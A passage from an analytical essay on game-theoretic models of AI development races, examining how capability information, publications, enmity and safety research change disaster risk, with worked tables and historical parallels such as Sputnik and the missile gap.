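again with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, each developer uses half of its capability for precautions and half for speed. Strong developers are careful and weak ones reckless, and the strongest still wins.

For two developers with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the disaster risk is zero with no information, 1/3 with private information and 5/12 with public information. Armstrong and colleagues called this increase the curse of too much information. The table adds three other cases from their formulas.

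| Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Ignorance of everything is the safest condition in each row, but the order of the other two varies. At an enmity of 1, the game resembles an auction in which developers bid by giving up safety and only the winner's bid takes effect. When µ is 2, the winner's capability averages 4/3. If capabilities are private, half of that goes into precautions, so safety averages 2/3. If they are public, the winner's safety equals its margin, which also averages 2/3, but only up to a maximum of 1. The margin is above 1 in a quarter of races, and the excess adds no safety, so average safety drops to 7/12. When µ is 1, no margin can exceed 1, and the risk is the same whether capabilities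 are private or public.

At lower enmity, public information can be safer, because when the follower is fairly content to lose, the leader can take more precautions than it would dare to take without that information. For values of µ of at least 1 + e, public information is riskier in the formulas when µ exceeds ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square. The cube must be an error, because at an enmity of 1 it puts the threshold at 3. Public information would then be safer at a µ of 2, but the risk there is 5/12 with public information and 1/3 without it.

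### Publications when capabilities are private

In the researcher's case, the leader's capability is 1.2 and the follower's rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If enmity is 1 and the follower acquires the method without the leader's knowledge, the leader's safety level stays at 0.6 and the risk stays at 0.4. The follower's spillover weight is therefore zero, whereas it was 1 when everyone could see the margin. The leader's own weight is −1/2, because it puts half of any capability it gains into precautions. If the follower gains enough to overtake the leader, the race becomes safer. At 1.5, for example, the new leader would choose a safety level of 0.75.

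A secret transfer between laboratories might work this way, but a publication does not, because the leader can read it too. The leader then knows that rivals who lacked the method now have it, even though it still cannot see how far they have progressed.

Suppose µ is 2 and the leader does not know how capable its rival was, but believes a publication has made the rival 0.2 more capable. If the rival still uses half of its capability for precautions, its score has gone up by 0.1, and the leader's best reply is to lower its safety level from 0.6 to 0.55. The publication then adds 0.05 to the risk, a quarter of what it adds when the margin is known. This counts only the leader's immediate response. The rival would adjust as well, and a full solution might give a different number. In this calculation the leader reacts to what it believes the paper did, so it cuts its precautions by the same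 0.05 even if the rival never read the paper or had already found the method.

Some publications also reveal a laboratory's position in the race by reporting how well its system performs. This makes a race with private information more like one with public information. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals half its capability when information is private and its whole margin when information is public. Publishing results therefore makes the race safer if the follower is less than half as capable as the leader, and more dangerous otherwise. If the leader's capability is 1.2, learning that the follower's is 0.4 lowers the risk from 0.4 to 0.2, while learning that it is 0.9 raises the risk to 0.7. In practice, such information tends to arrive late. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, for example, models a firm's internal capabilities as observable only after a deployment lag.

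A paper can convey news of this kind without containing any know-how. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders patch vulnerable systems. But because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, a rival can also infer from the warning that the laboratory is probably advanced. The rival may then start its next research effort sooner, even though the warning in this model adds nothing to its capability.

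In Ding's example, 70 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and a rival prefers to accelerate if it thinks a laboratory is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced. A rival that saw every such finding would always accelerate. But advanced laboratories lose more than others when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, and a voluntary warning is weaker evidence that a laboratory is advanced. With a fairly generous reward for reporting, advanced laboratories publish 18 percent of their dangerous findings, the others publish 28 percent, and the rival accelerates after 61 percent of warnings.

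Warnings still reduce accidents in that case, because the patching does more good than the acceleration does harm. Ding proves that this always holds when a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident it would also suffer from. Such a laboratory would not accept the cost of publishing and a faster rival unless warning reduced the risk overall. The proof fails once somebody else rewards warnings. In the example, a modest reward reduces accidents further, but a large enough one makes the rival accelerate after every warning and leaves the world worse off than if nobody had warned. Adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the share of public warnings that provoke acceleration from 61 to 8 percent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

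The result holds only if the rival believes it can still overcome the lead. As Ding points out, evidence of an insurmountable lead would discourage the rival. The real episodes are also ambiguous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own programme of trusted access for cybersecurity soon afterwards, but we cannot tell from the public record whether the warning changed its release schedule, and Anthropic's announcement also included capability results. A better example is OpenAI's own report that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough. Without revealing a method, the rumours were apparently enough to redirect a leading laboratory's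 research.

### When openness about capabilities is safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues model luck and hidden capabilities together, which changes the 2016 conclusion about information. In their main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. Below that, the race is safer if the two states know each other's capabilities. At every value of m, it is still at least as safe for states not to know their own capability as for each to know only its own. As m approaches zero, both states take full precautions whatever they know.

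They explain this by how each kind of race ends without luck. When capabilities are public, the follower comes close enough to undercut the leader, and the two finish with nearly equal scores. Tiny differences then decide the winner, so a little luck sharply reduces how much a small cut in safety improves the chance of winning, and both sides become more careful. When capabilities are private, the stronger state usually finishes well ahead. A little luck hardly changes its chance of winning or its choice of precautions, and weak states keep taking risks because they do not know that they are hopelessly behind.

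The crossing at an m of 6 is specific to that pair of values for µ and e. With those values, public knowledge adds danger above the crossing, but the extra danger practically vanishes when luck plays no part. The 2016 formulas then give a risk of 0.495 with either kind of information. Larger values of µ leave a clear difference even without luck, as the second row of the table above shows.

A paper that only reveals capabilities may therefore be helpful in an uncertain field and harmful in a mature one. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly recommend disclosure while decisiveness is low. They also suggest agreements that share technology with states that are far behind, or pay them, in return for not racing. Publishing differs from such agreements because it does not require the follower to stop competing.

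### When the loser's precautions count as well

Counting the loser's precautions raises the risk partly because each state then benefits less from its own care. In the no-information version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, at an enmity of 1, both states' safety levels are proportional to the weight on the winner's precautions, so each state takes half as many precautions if that weight falls from 1 to one half. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to pollution, where states have cut sulphur emissions, much of which fall on their own territory, faster than nitrogen oxides, which drift further.

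With private information and an enmity below 1, a weak state that will probably lose gains little from speed, and its own recklessness could spoil a rival's victory that would have benefited it. If enmity is low enough and the loser's weight high enough, such a state takes full precautions, and the most reckless competitors are those of fairly high capability. Their recklessness is more dangerous because they are more likely to win.

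In the running example, with known capabilities, an m of 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 0.80 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.87 at 0.3 if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally. The follower takes no precautions at either margin. The publication adds about 0.07 to the risk, roughly half of what it adds when only the winner's precautions count.

### Sputnik, missiles and a South African bomb

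Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with past technology races, one for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public information. The space race is their example of a small gap with public information. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit four months later, after a failed attempt in December. Sputnik plainly made a close rival hurry. But the space race is weak evidence about disasters that harm everyone, because the failed attempt endangered nobody outside the programme, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this race probably carried less overall risk than many others.

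The race for intercontinental missiles is their example of a large gap under private information. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States built quickly because it believed it was behind. In 1961 it turned out that the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

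The timing of the American missile build-up does not fit very well with the idea that ignorance of the margin drove it. In a September 1961 memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, estimates within the intelligence community ran from "a few" Soviet launchers to 125, and the official figure of 50 to 100 was "probably too high". Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, but according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, it emerged once he was in office that there was no gap and the United States was, if anything, ahead. Yet the American arsenal grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the mistake had come to light, when it should have slowed if ignorance had been driving it. The episode also concerns how many missiles each side built, while the model is about precautions in developing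 a new technology.

The article uses South Africa's nuclear programme as an example of the benefit of secrecy when the gap is small, claiming that the country avoided provoking a race by hiding its work. But according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a Soviet satellite discovered the test site in the Kalahari on 30 July 1977, two years before the date the article gives for the first weapon. The Nuclear Museum recounts that the government, under international pressure, then cancelled the planned test and ordered the site dismantled, and that the UN Security Council announced an arms embargo. No rival started racing after the programme was exposed. It is also hard to identify a close competitor, since the superpowers had had the bomb for decades. The article calls the 1979 weapon thermonuclear, but the James Martin Center's chronology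 describes a gun-type fission device, a much simpler kind of bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the example of the remaining combination, a large gap that everyone knows about. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but did not. The model could explain this, but so could fear of sanctions and the appeal of help with civilian nuclear power. The historical cases can illustrate the mechanism but cannot test it, because there is only one hand-picked case for each combination, and margins and enmity were not measured in any of them.

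The article's example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it was spending heavily to build one while giving less weight to safety. The model predicts this pattern when decisiveness (m) rises. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen as well as decisiveness, and either could explain the change. A further difficulty, reported in a footnote, is that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, when there was no longer a German rival to compete with.

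## Followers who gamble when far behind

A follower that expects to lose may take a risk that it would refuse if it were level with the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a race model around this possibility in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Helping the follower can remove most of the risk in their model, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, which Trager co-wrote, it lowered the risk only a little, and only when luck played a large part. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a working draft that its authors call preliminary.

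### A race in which knowledge makes deployment safer

Two states compete to be the first to successfully deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which the other can see. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy and, if so, which version. A state at level 2 can deploy the level-2 version or the cruder level-1 version, while a state at level 1 has only the cruder one. If the race is still open at the end of the period, each state below level 3 moves up a level with probability α.

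A state that deploys the most capable version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ0. If it deploys a version one level below its limit, which it understands better, the probability falls to δ1. The crude level-1 version is therefore riskier when a level-1 follower deploys it (δ0) than when a level-2 leader does (δ1). A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risking a disaster.

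An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and then the race continues. This happens with probability σ1 for the crude version and a lower probability, σ2, for the level-2 version. An attempt with the crude version therefore ends the race, in victory or disaster, with probability 1 − σ1. If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version goes first. If their versions are equally capable, the order is random.

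The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, while a disaster gives both −1. These are the payoffs of the 2016 model with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity means the same thing in both models.

### When the gamble pays

If a follower is at level 1 and its rival is at level 2 and will probably win, the follower can expect to lose about e by waiting. An attempt with the crude version ends the race with probability 1 − σ1, which avoids that loss, but it also brings a loss of 1 with probability δ0. The gamble is therefore worthwhile when e(1 − σ1) is greater than roughly δ0.

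If the follower reaches level 2, it can deploy the same crude version at a lower risk, δ1. It also has less reason to hurry, because two equal states that both wait have an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose only half of e. Deploying the crude version is still worthwhile if e(1 − σ1)/2 is greater than δ1.

Stafford and colleagues compare the risk when one state is a level behind (the gap) with the risk when both are at level 2 (the tie). They prove the following pattern for a low δ1, an intermediate δ0 and a rate of progress α that is either low enough or high enough:

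- If e(1 − σ1) is above a threshold τ, the gap is riskier than the tie.
- If it is between 2δ1 and τ, the tie is riskier than the gap.
- If it is 2δ1 or less, neither carries any risk, because both states wait until one has mastered the technology.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Stafford and colleagues calculate that the gap is at least as risky as the tie for many other values when enmity and 1 − σ1 are both high.

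The draft illustrates the pattern with δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01, which puts τ between 0.02 and 0.15. It does not report τ's exact value, but solving the model gives about 0.11, close to δ0, as the rough rule suggests. The table shows the disaster risk at several levels of enmity when 1 − σ1 is 0.14. These risks are not in the draft but were calculated from its payoffs and probabilities.

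| Enmity (e) | What the states do in the gap | Risk in the gap | Risk in the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | Both wait | 3.36% | 6.76% |
| 0.50 | Leader deploys the crude version, follower waits | 6.73% | 6.76% |
| 0.90 | Both deploy the crude version | 40.74% | 6.76% |

At an enmity of 0.9, each attempt by the follower has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. The follower accepts these odds because it considers losing almost as bad as a disaster.

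With these values, the follower gambles only if its enmity is above about 0.79. On a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0, this means it gambles only if it values a disaster at about −0.26 or higher. A government that feared extinction much more than defeat would not gamble. If the crude version worked better, so that an attempt ended the race half of the time and the danger of disaster stayed the same, an enmity of about 0.2 would be enough.

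### Three kinds of follower, and help that stops halfway

A publication that lets the follower catch up can therefore have very different effects at different levels of enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower has little hope of winning with its crude version and does not try. Helping it catch up raises the risk by only 0.03 of a percentage point with these values, because the leader is already deploying the crude version and a cautious attempt is about equally dangerous whichever state makes it. At an enmity of 0.15, the leader would have waited too, and the same help doubles the risk from 3.4 to 6.8 percent.

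At an enmity of 0.9, the follower is desperate, and its technology works just well enough to make gambling seem worthwhile. Bringing it level with the leader cuts the risk from 41 to 7 percent, so its spillover weight is strongly negative. In the 2016 model, bringing the follower level at that enmity raises the risk.

The researcher's paper, however, only narrows the gap, and a model with three knowledge levels has no exact equivalent of that. Help that doesn't produce a tie could take at least two forms, and their effects differ at an enmity of 0.9.

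The paper might help the follower learn faster. If the follower's chance of reaching level 2 rises from 1 to 5 percent per period, it still gambles, and the risk falls only from 41 to 37 percent. If the chance rises to 7 percent instead, the follower is likely enough to catch up that it prefers to wait, and the risk falls to 7 percent. A small difference in how much the paper helps the follower can therefore make a large difference to the risk.

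Alternatively, the paper might make the crude version more effective without making anyone understand it better. Suppose the chance that an attempt ends the race rises from 12 to 14 percent as a result. The follower then gambles instead of waiting, and the risk rises from about 8 percent to 41 percent. Stafford and colleagues similarly expect that a frustrated follower, at first too weak to act, will become more reckless as it starts to catch up.

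They write that when a follower is ready to gamble, the world might be safer if other countries helped it catch up, or helped the leader get so far ahead that the follower gave up. But they warn against applying this generally, and suggest that outsiders may do more good by reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to deploy. They see the model mainly as a way to recognise dangerous moments. In related work, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines bargains in which the leader shares discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return.

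Stafford and colleagues also consider what would happen if rival powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. Openness would make bitter rivals more careful if it brought them to the same level, but it could turn harmless followers into capable ones and raise the risk dramatically. They suspect more competitors would add to the danger, since each would have less hope of winning by waiting for a safe version. A state with a temporary lead might also rush to use it before the others caught up. Researchers who publish openly cannot choose which of these effects their work will have.

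### Safety research that leads to deployment

The publications discussed so far improve capability. A paper that makes the technology safer can also backfire through *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. In this model, a state that had been waiting may decide that its most capable version is now safe enough to deploy.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, α is 0.25, σ1 is 0.5, σ2 is 0.05 and δ1 is 0.05. One state starts a level behind. Stafford and colleagues show in a chart how the total risk changes with δ0, the danger of deploying at the limit of one's knowledge. Solving the model gives these values:

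| Danger of deploying at the limit (δ0) | What the states do | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Wait in the gap, deploy the crude version if tied | 3.7% |
| 19% | Leader deploys the crude version, both deploy at the limit if tied | 9.6% |
| 16% | Both always deploy at the limit | 17.1% |

Safety research that cut δ0 from 22 to 16 percent would more than quadruple the total risk. Part of the increase comes from the leader trying to end the race sooner. When δ0 is 19 percent, the leader knows that a tie would lead both states to deploy their most capable versions, so it deploys its crude version now. Once both states always deploy at the limit, further safety improvements reduce the risk, but even cutting δ0 almost to 5 percent would leave the total at about 5 percent, higher than when δ0 was 22 percent.

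Higher enmity makes such a reversal less likely. States that badly want to win already deploy their most capable versions, so making those versions safer cannot change which ones they deploy. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until those results would greatly reduce the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They give the example of autonomous weapons, where a partial improvement in reliability might persuade governments to remove human control too early.

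Risk compensation can occur without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single laboratory that chooses a capability level C after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. The laboratory survives with probability exp(−C/S) and values survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without AI compared with a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is below k. If k is 1 and S is 1, the laboratory builds nothing and is certain to survive. If S rises to 2, it chooses C = 1 and has a 61 percent chance of survival. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47 percent.

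The result depends on the laboratory always being able to build something more capable. If C cannot exceed 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 leaves C unchanged and raises the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent. This probably explains why flying became safer. Early improvements led more people to fly, but airlines now gain little from flying more recklessly, so further improvements save lives.

A commenter on those notes objected that AI developers may never hold back much, in which case there is no restraint for safety work to remove. The reply was that there was indeed little restraint at the time, but there would probably be more as systems became both more valuable and more dangerous. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model on safety grounds suggests that some restraint now exists. The commenter also pointed out that much safety research shows developers how dangerous their systems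 are, which would make them more careful.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also worked with others on a related model of companies that trade safety for performance. Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version, and its *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. A footnote adds that for a breakthrough to increase risk requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". This is a good reason to treat the fourfold increase above as an extreme case. A smaller benefit than expected is much more plausible, and would seldom be a reason to keep a safety result secret.

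### What the result depends on

When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk. This choice matters most for the claim that states show more restraint once the follower catches up. At an enmity of 0.99, with the other values as in the first table, two tied states could both deploy the crude version, which gives a risk of 7 percent. But they could also both deploy the level-2 version at their limit, because neither wants to be the only cautious one, and the risk is then 43 percent. If both states expect that outcome in a tie, the risk while one is still behind is 42 percent, so helping the follower catch up does not reduce the risk.

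The three knowledge levels are also a simplification. Stafford and colleagues do not think restraint requires an exact tie, and suggest that followers may become more careful as the gap shrinks. This would favour publishing the researcher's paper if the follower is already desperate. But we cannot tell from the model how far the gap must shrink before followers become more careful, and the examples of partial help above suggest that the change could be sudden.

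In the model, knowledge also grows at a fixed pace and costs nothing, so no state can speed up its research or save money by dropping out. Stafford and colleagues expect that in a race where a follower can give up, effort and corner-cutting would both peak around the point where it is about to quit.

They test some of the other assumptions in extensions. If a disaster harms only the state that causes it, the leader no longer has to deploy early to stop the follower from causing one, but the main results still hold in their examples. The results are also largely similar if the third level is as dangerous as the others. With three states, a three-way tie is safest when enmity and 1 − σ1 are both high, and a single leader is safest when either is fairly low. In between, two leaders and one follower can be the safest combination, so bringing all three states level may add risk.

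The most important assumption is that knowledge increases safety. In a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe, and the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Suppose the winner takes everything, a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and their uncertainty parameter is 0.1. Their equations then give a risk of 0.4 percent at a margin of 0.5, 2.7 percent at a margin of 0.3, and 15 percent in a tie, where both states race.

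The follower gambles in both models, but catching up raises the risk in Roussel and colleagues' model and lowers it in Stafford and colleagues'. In the first, any state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, however much it knows. A stronger follower is just as reckless and more likely to win, and if it draws level, the leader stops pausing. In the second, the follower is dangerous because it does not understand what it is deploying, and it gains that understanding by catching up.

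Jensen and colleagues come closer to the pessimistic view. In their model, subsidies that even out developers' capabilities can be harmless if safety measures reduce performance only slightly. But if the measures reduce it a lot, which they consider more likely, developers with similar capabilities cut corners on safety to compete. Trager also co-wrote this study, so the disagreement reflects different assumptions more than different schools of thought.

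The content of a paper therefore matters as well as its effect on the gap between leader and follower. A method that also helps the follower predict and control its system could make a gamble less dangerous or unnecessary. A recipe that only produces a stronger model gives the follower capability without the better understanding that makes catching up safer in this race model.

### Trailing players in other contests

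Economists studied gambling from behind long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, advise a contestant in a weak position to make its results as variable as possible, and one in a strong position to make them as consistent as possible. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, find that patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. They also give a condition under which both the leader and the follower take risks when the contest is close.

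The nearest parallel to the three kinds of follower is in *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023). Two contestants pay to stay in a contest, and each can advance steadily or make a risky move. A follower that stays in always takes the risky move, even if it is slower on average. If both advanced steadily, the gap would never change, and the follower would be paying to stay in a contest it was going to lose. Once it falls far enough behind, it quits.

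The larger the prize relative to the cost of competing, the further behind a follower can fall before it quits. If the prize for powerful AI is as large as developers believe, few followers will fall far enough behind to quit, and more will be in the range where they gamble. If the risky move is somewhat better on average than the safe one, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to quitting, in order to force it out. A publication that brings a follower back from the point of quitting could therefore make both sides take risks.

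*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) describes a different gamble, in which the follower chooses a less promising line of research because it differs from the leader's, and on average falls further behind as a result. Such a follower might not use the researcher's method, since copying the leader offers little chance of overtaking the leader.

In these contests, a risky choice makes a player's own progress less predictable but does not endanger everyone. An unusual research programme, for example, can be safe even if it is unlikely to succeed. The contest models therefore support the claim that followers gamble, but not that their gambles cause disasters.

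The best field evidence for the pattern comes from weightlifting, where athletes announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) analysed 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at international competitions between 1990 and 2006. Athletes in sixth place attempted 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first place, which is half the usual increase from one round to the next. The extra risk shrank below sixth place, and athletes below seventeenth, who had little hope of a medal, took about as much risk as the leader.

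Other evidence is mixed. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* finds no support, in a natural experiment with professional teams, for the prediction that trailing sides take more risk. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites work by Taylor on mutual funds in which leading managers took more risk and trailing managers took less. In the simplified AI race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, however, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

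## Leaders who can wait

As Bostrom pointed out, a leader can use its margin as time for safety work, and a publication that helps the follower leaves the leader less time. This is a loss only if the leader would have used that time for safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when a firm that cares only about profit would slow down. The answer depends heavily on what the firm expects its rival to do after catching up.

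### A race against a safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. At full speed, a firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above it. The follower's systems add nothing to the hazard. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

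Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits of exp(αA − βB), where α is greater than β. Each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance equally.

A firm *races* at speed 1, *pauses* at speed 0 and *paces* at speed g, the speed at which the threshold advances. If the leader paces while the follower races, the gap closes at a rate of 1 − g. When g is 1/2, the follower catches up after one unit of time if the leader's margin is 0.5, and after 0.6 units if it is 0.3. By cutting the margin from 0.5 to 0.3, the researcher's paper therefore shortens the time in which the leader could pace by 0.4 units.

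Fudenberg and Koh compare a pattern in which both firms always race with one they call the pacing profile. In the pacing profile, the follower races until it is level with the leader. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, possibly zero, and then pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. A leader on the threshold advances with it. Once the firms are level, they both advance with the threshold, first pausing together if they are above it. If they are too far above it for waiting to be worthwhile, both race instead.

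### How much danger makes firms hold back

Which pattern can last depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual hazard. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2. If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, from the growth rate of its profits. If only one slows, it loses (1 − g)α, or 1, because its rival's progress goes on hurting it. Those two losses are the cutoffs:

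- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold never pace forever in any equilibrium where speeds depend only on current positions.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

The middle range fits what some executives say. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. A firm in the middle range would answer the same way, because it prefers joint restraint but will race if its rival does.

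Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises to 3/4, the cutoffs halve to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.6, which used to permit universal racing, now rules it out. Staying within safe limits requires less sacrifice when the threshold rises faster. In Stafford and colleagues' race, safety research could instead tempt a waiting state to deploy, because a safer system makes deployment more attractive.

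### One slowdown with two possible endings

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle range. The leader is on the threshold at 0.20, the follower is at 0.10, and the discount rate is 3. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then races on, the leader has given up its lead for a short safe interval, and pacing is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profits. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader does not slow down.

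If both firms would pace once they were level, the formula in the paper's appendix gives the same slowdown a value of 0.3699, and the leader accepts it. The gap, the hazard and the leader's first move are the same in both cases, and the only difference is how the firms are expected to behave after the follower catches up.

A publication that narrows the gap can therefore be harmless, harmful or helpful. If the follower will always race and the effective hazard is below 1, the leader races at any margin, so the researcher's paper removes lead time that the leader would not have used. If the hazard is above 1 instead, the leader gains by pacing for as long as its lead lasts. The paper then cuts that safe period from 1 unit of time to 0.6, which is the loss Bostrom worried about.

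If both firms expect to slow down once they are level, however, a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to slow down before then. Fudenberg and Koh prove that widening the gap never makes a racing leader pause. The leader's reward for slowing down is the joint restraint that begins when the follower catches up. A wider gap delays that reward, and the leader's advantage shrinks for longer before it arrives.

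The table applies this to the researcher's paper. It assumes that the leader is on the threshold, that α, β, g and the discount rate are the same as before, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Under these assumptions, the leader paces if exp(−6G) is at least 5(1 − λ)/(2 + λ), where G is the gap. This condition and the table are calculated from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

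| Hazard | Largest gap at which the leader paces | At a margin of 0.5 | At a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | Races | Races |
| 0.90 | 0.29 | Races | Races |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | Races | Paces |
| 0.98 | 0.57 | Paces | Paces |
| 1.00 | Any | Paces | Paces |

At a hazard of 0.95, the paper turns a race that must eventually end in disaster into one with no danger. At 0.90, it falls just short. The model's unit of time is unusually long, since a discount rate of 3 makes one unit 30 years for a firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The numbers are only illustrative, so the direction of the effect matters more than the thresholds.

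A paper that helps both firms equally has no effect in the 2016 model, where only the margin matters, but in this model it pushes the frontier above the threshold. Suppose the firms are level on the threshold, the hazard is 0.9 and an unexpected paper adds 0.05 to each firm's capability. They pause for 0.1 units of time until safety catches up, with a 9 percent chance of disaster in the meantime. If the paper adds 0.1 instead, waiting is no longer worthwhile and both firms race forever. A capability paper can therefore end restraint without changing the margin, unless it advances safety just as much.

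### Whether a leader can be far enough ahead

The finding that a wide gap discourages slowing down depends partly on the formula for profits. In that formula, each unit of progress raises the leader's profits by the same proportion however far ahead it is, so the leader always has a reason to extend its lead. If the firms were instead dividing a fixed prize, a leader with almost all of it would gain little from further progress.

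*Racing to Ruin* allows for this. In that model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and the hazard applies only while at least one firm is developing. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues as long as the rate at which progress raises its profits exceeds the hazard rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, firms share a prize. Suppose the shares follow the same formula as the win probabilities in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race, with decisiveness at 10. Further progress then raises the leader's profits at a rate of 0.07 when it is 0.5 ahead, but 0.47 when it is 0.3 ahead.

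With a constant hazard of 0.2, this leader stops once it is 0.39 ahead. If a paper first moves the stopped rival forward by 0.2, the leader goes 0.2 further, which adds a disaster risk of about 4 percent. As in the 2016 model, a smaller lead makes the leader less cautious. Which formula is better depends on what the developers want. A company in a fast-growing market may always have more to gain, while a state that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival could decide that its lead is large enough.

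### What rivals can see

Restraint also depends on how soon each firm would notice the other racing. In an extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a new model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a deployment lag, L. Two firms start level and both pace, but each will race if it sees the other racing. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

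With the constants used above, pacing can survive a lag of up to 0.20 if the hazard is 0.7, and up to 0.61 if the hazard is 0.9. It cannot survive any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, but can survive a lag of any length if the hazard is 1 or above. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models. In the static models with hidden capability, secrecy often made the race safer, but developers in those models had no agreement to protect.

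This is a reason to separate a laboratory's results from its methods. Reporting how well an unreleased system performs shortens the lag and may help rivals trust each other. Explaining how to build it also changes the gap. A laboratory can report performance without explaining its methods, but a researcher with a new training method can mostly only explain the method.

More visibility doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, if news of a stop travels slowly enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and the race can continue forever. But when each firm suspects that the other might never stop, faster news also means that a firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops. At intermediate levels of trust, increasing transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, then restore it once detection is fast enough. If trust is very low, every equilibrium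 ends in disaster.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

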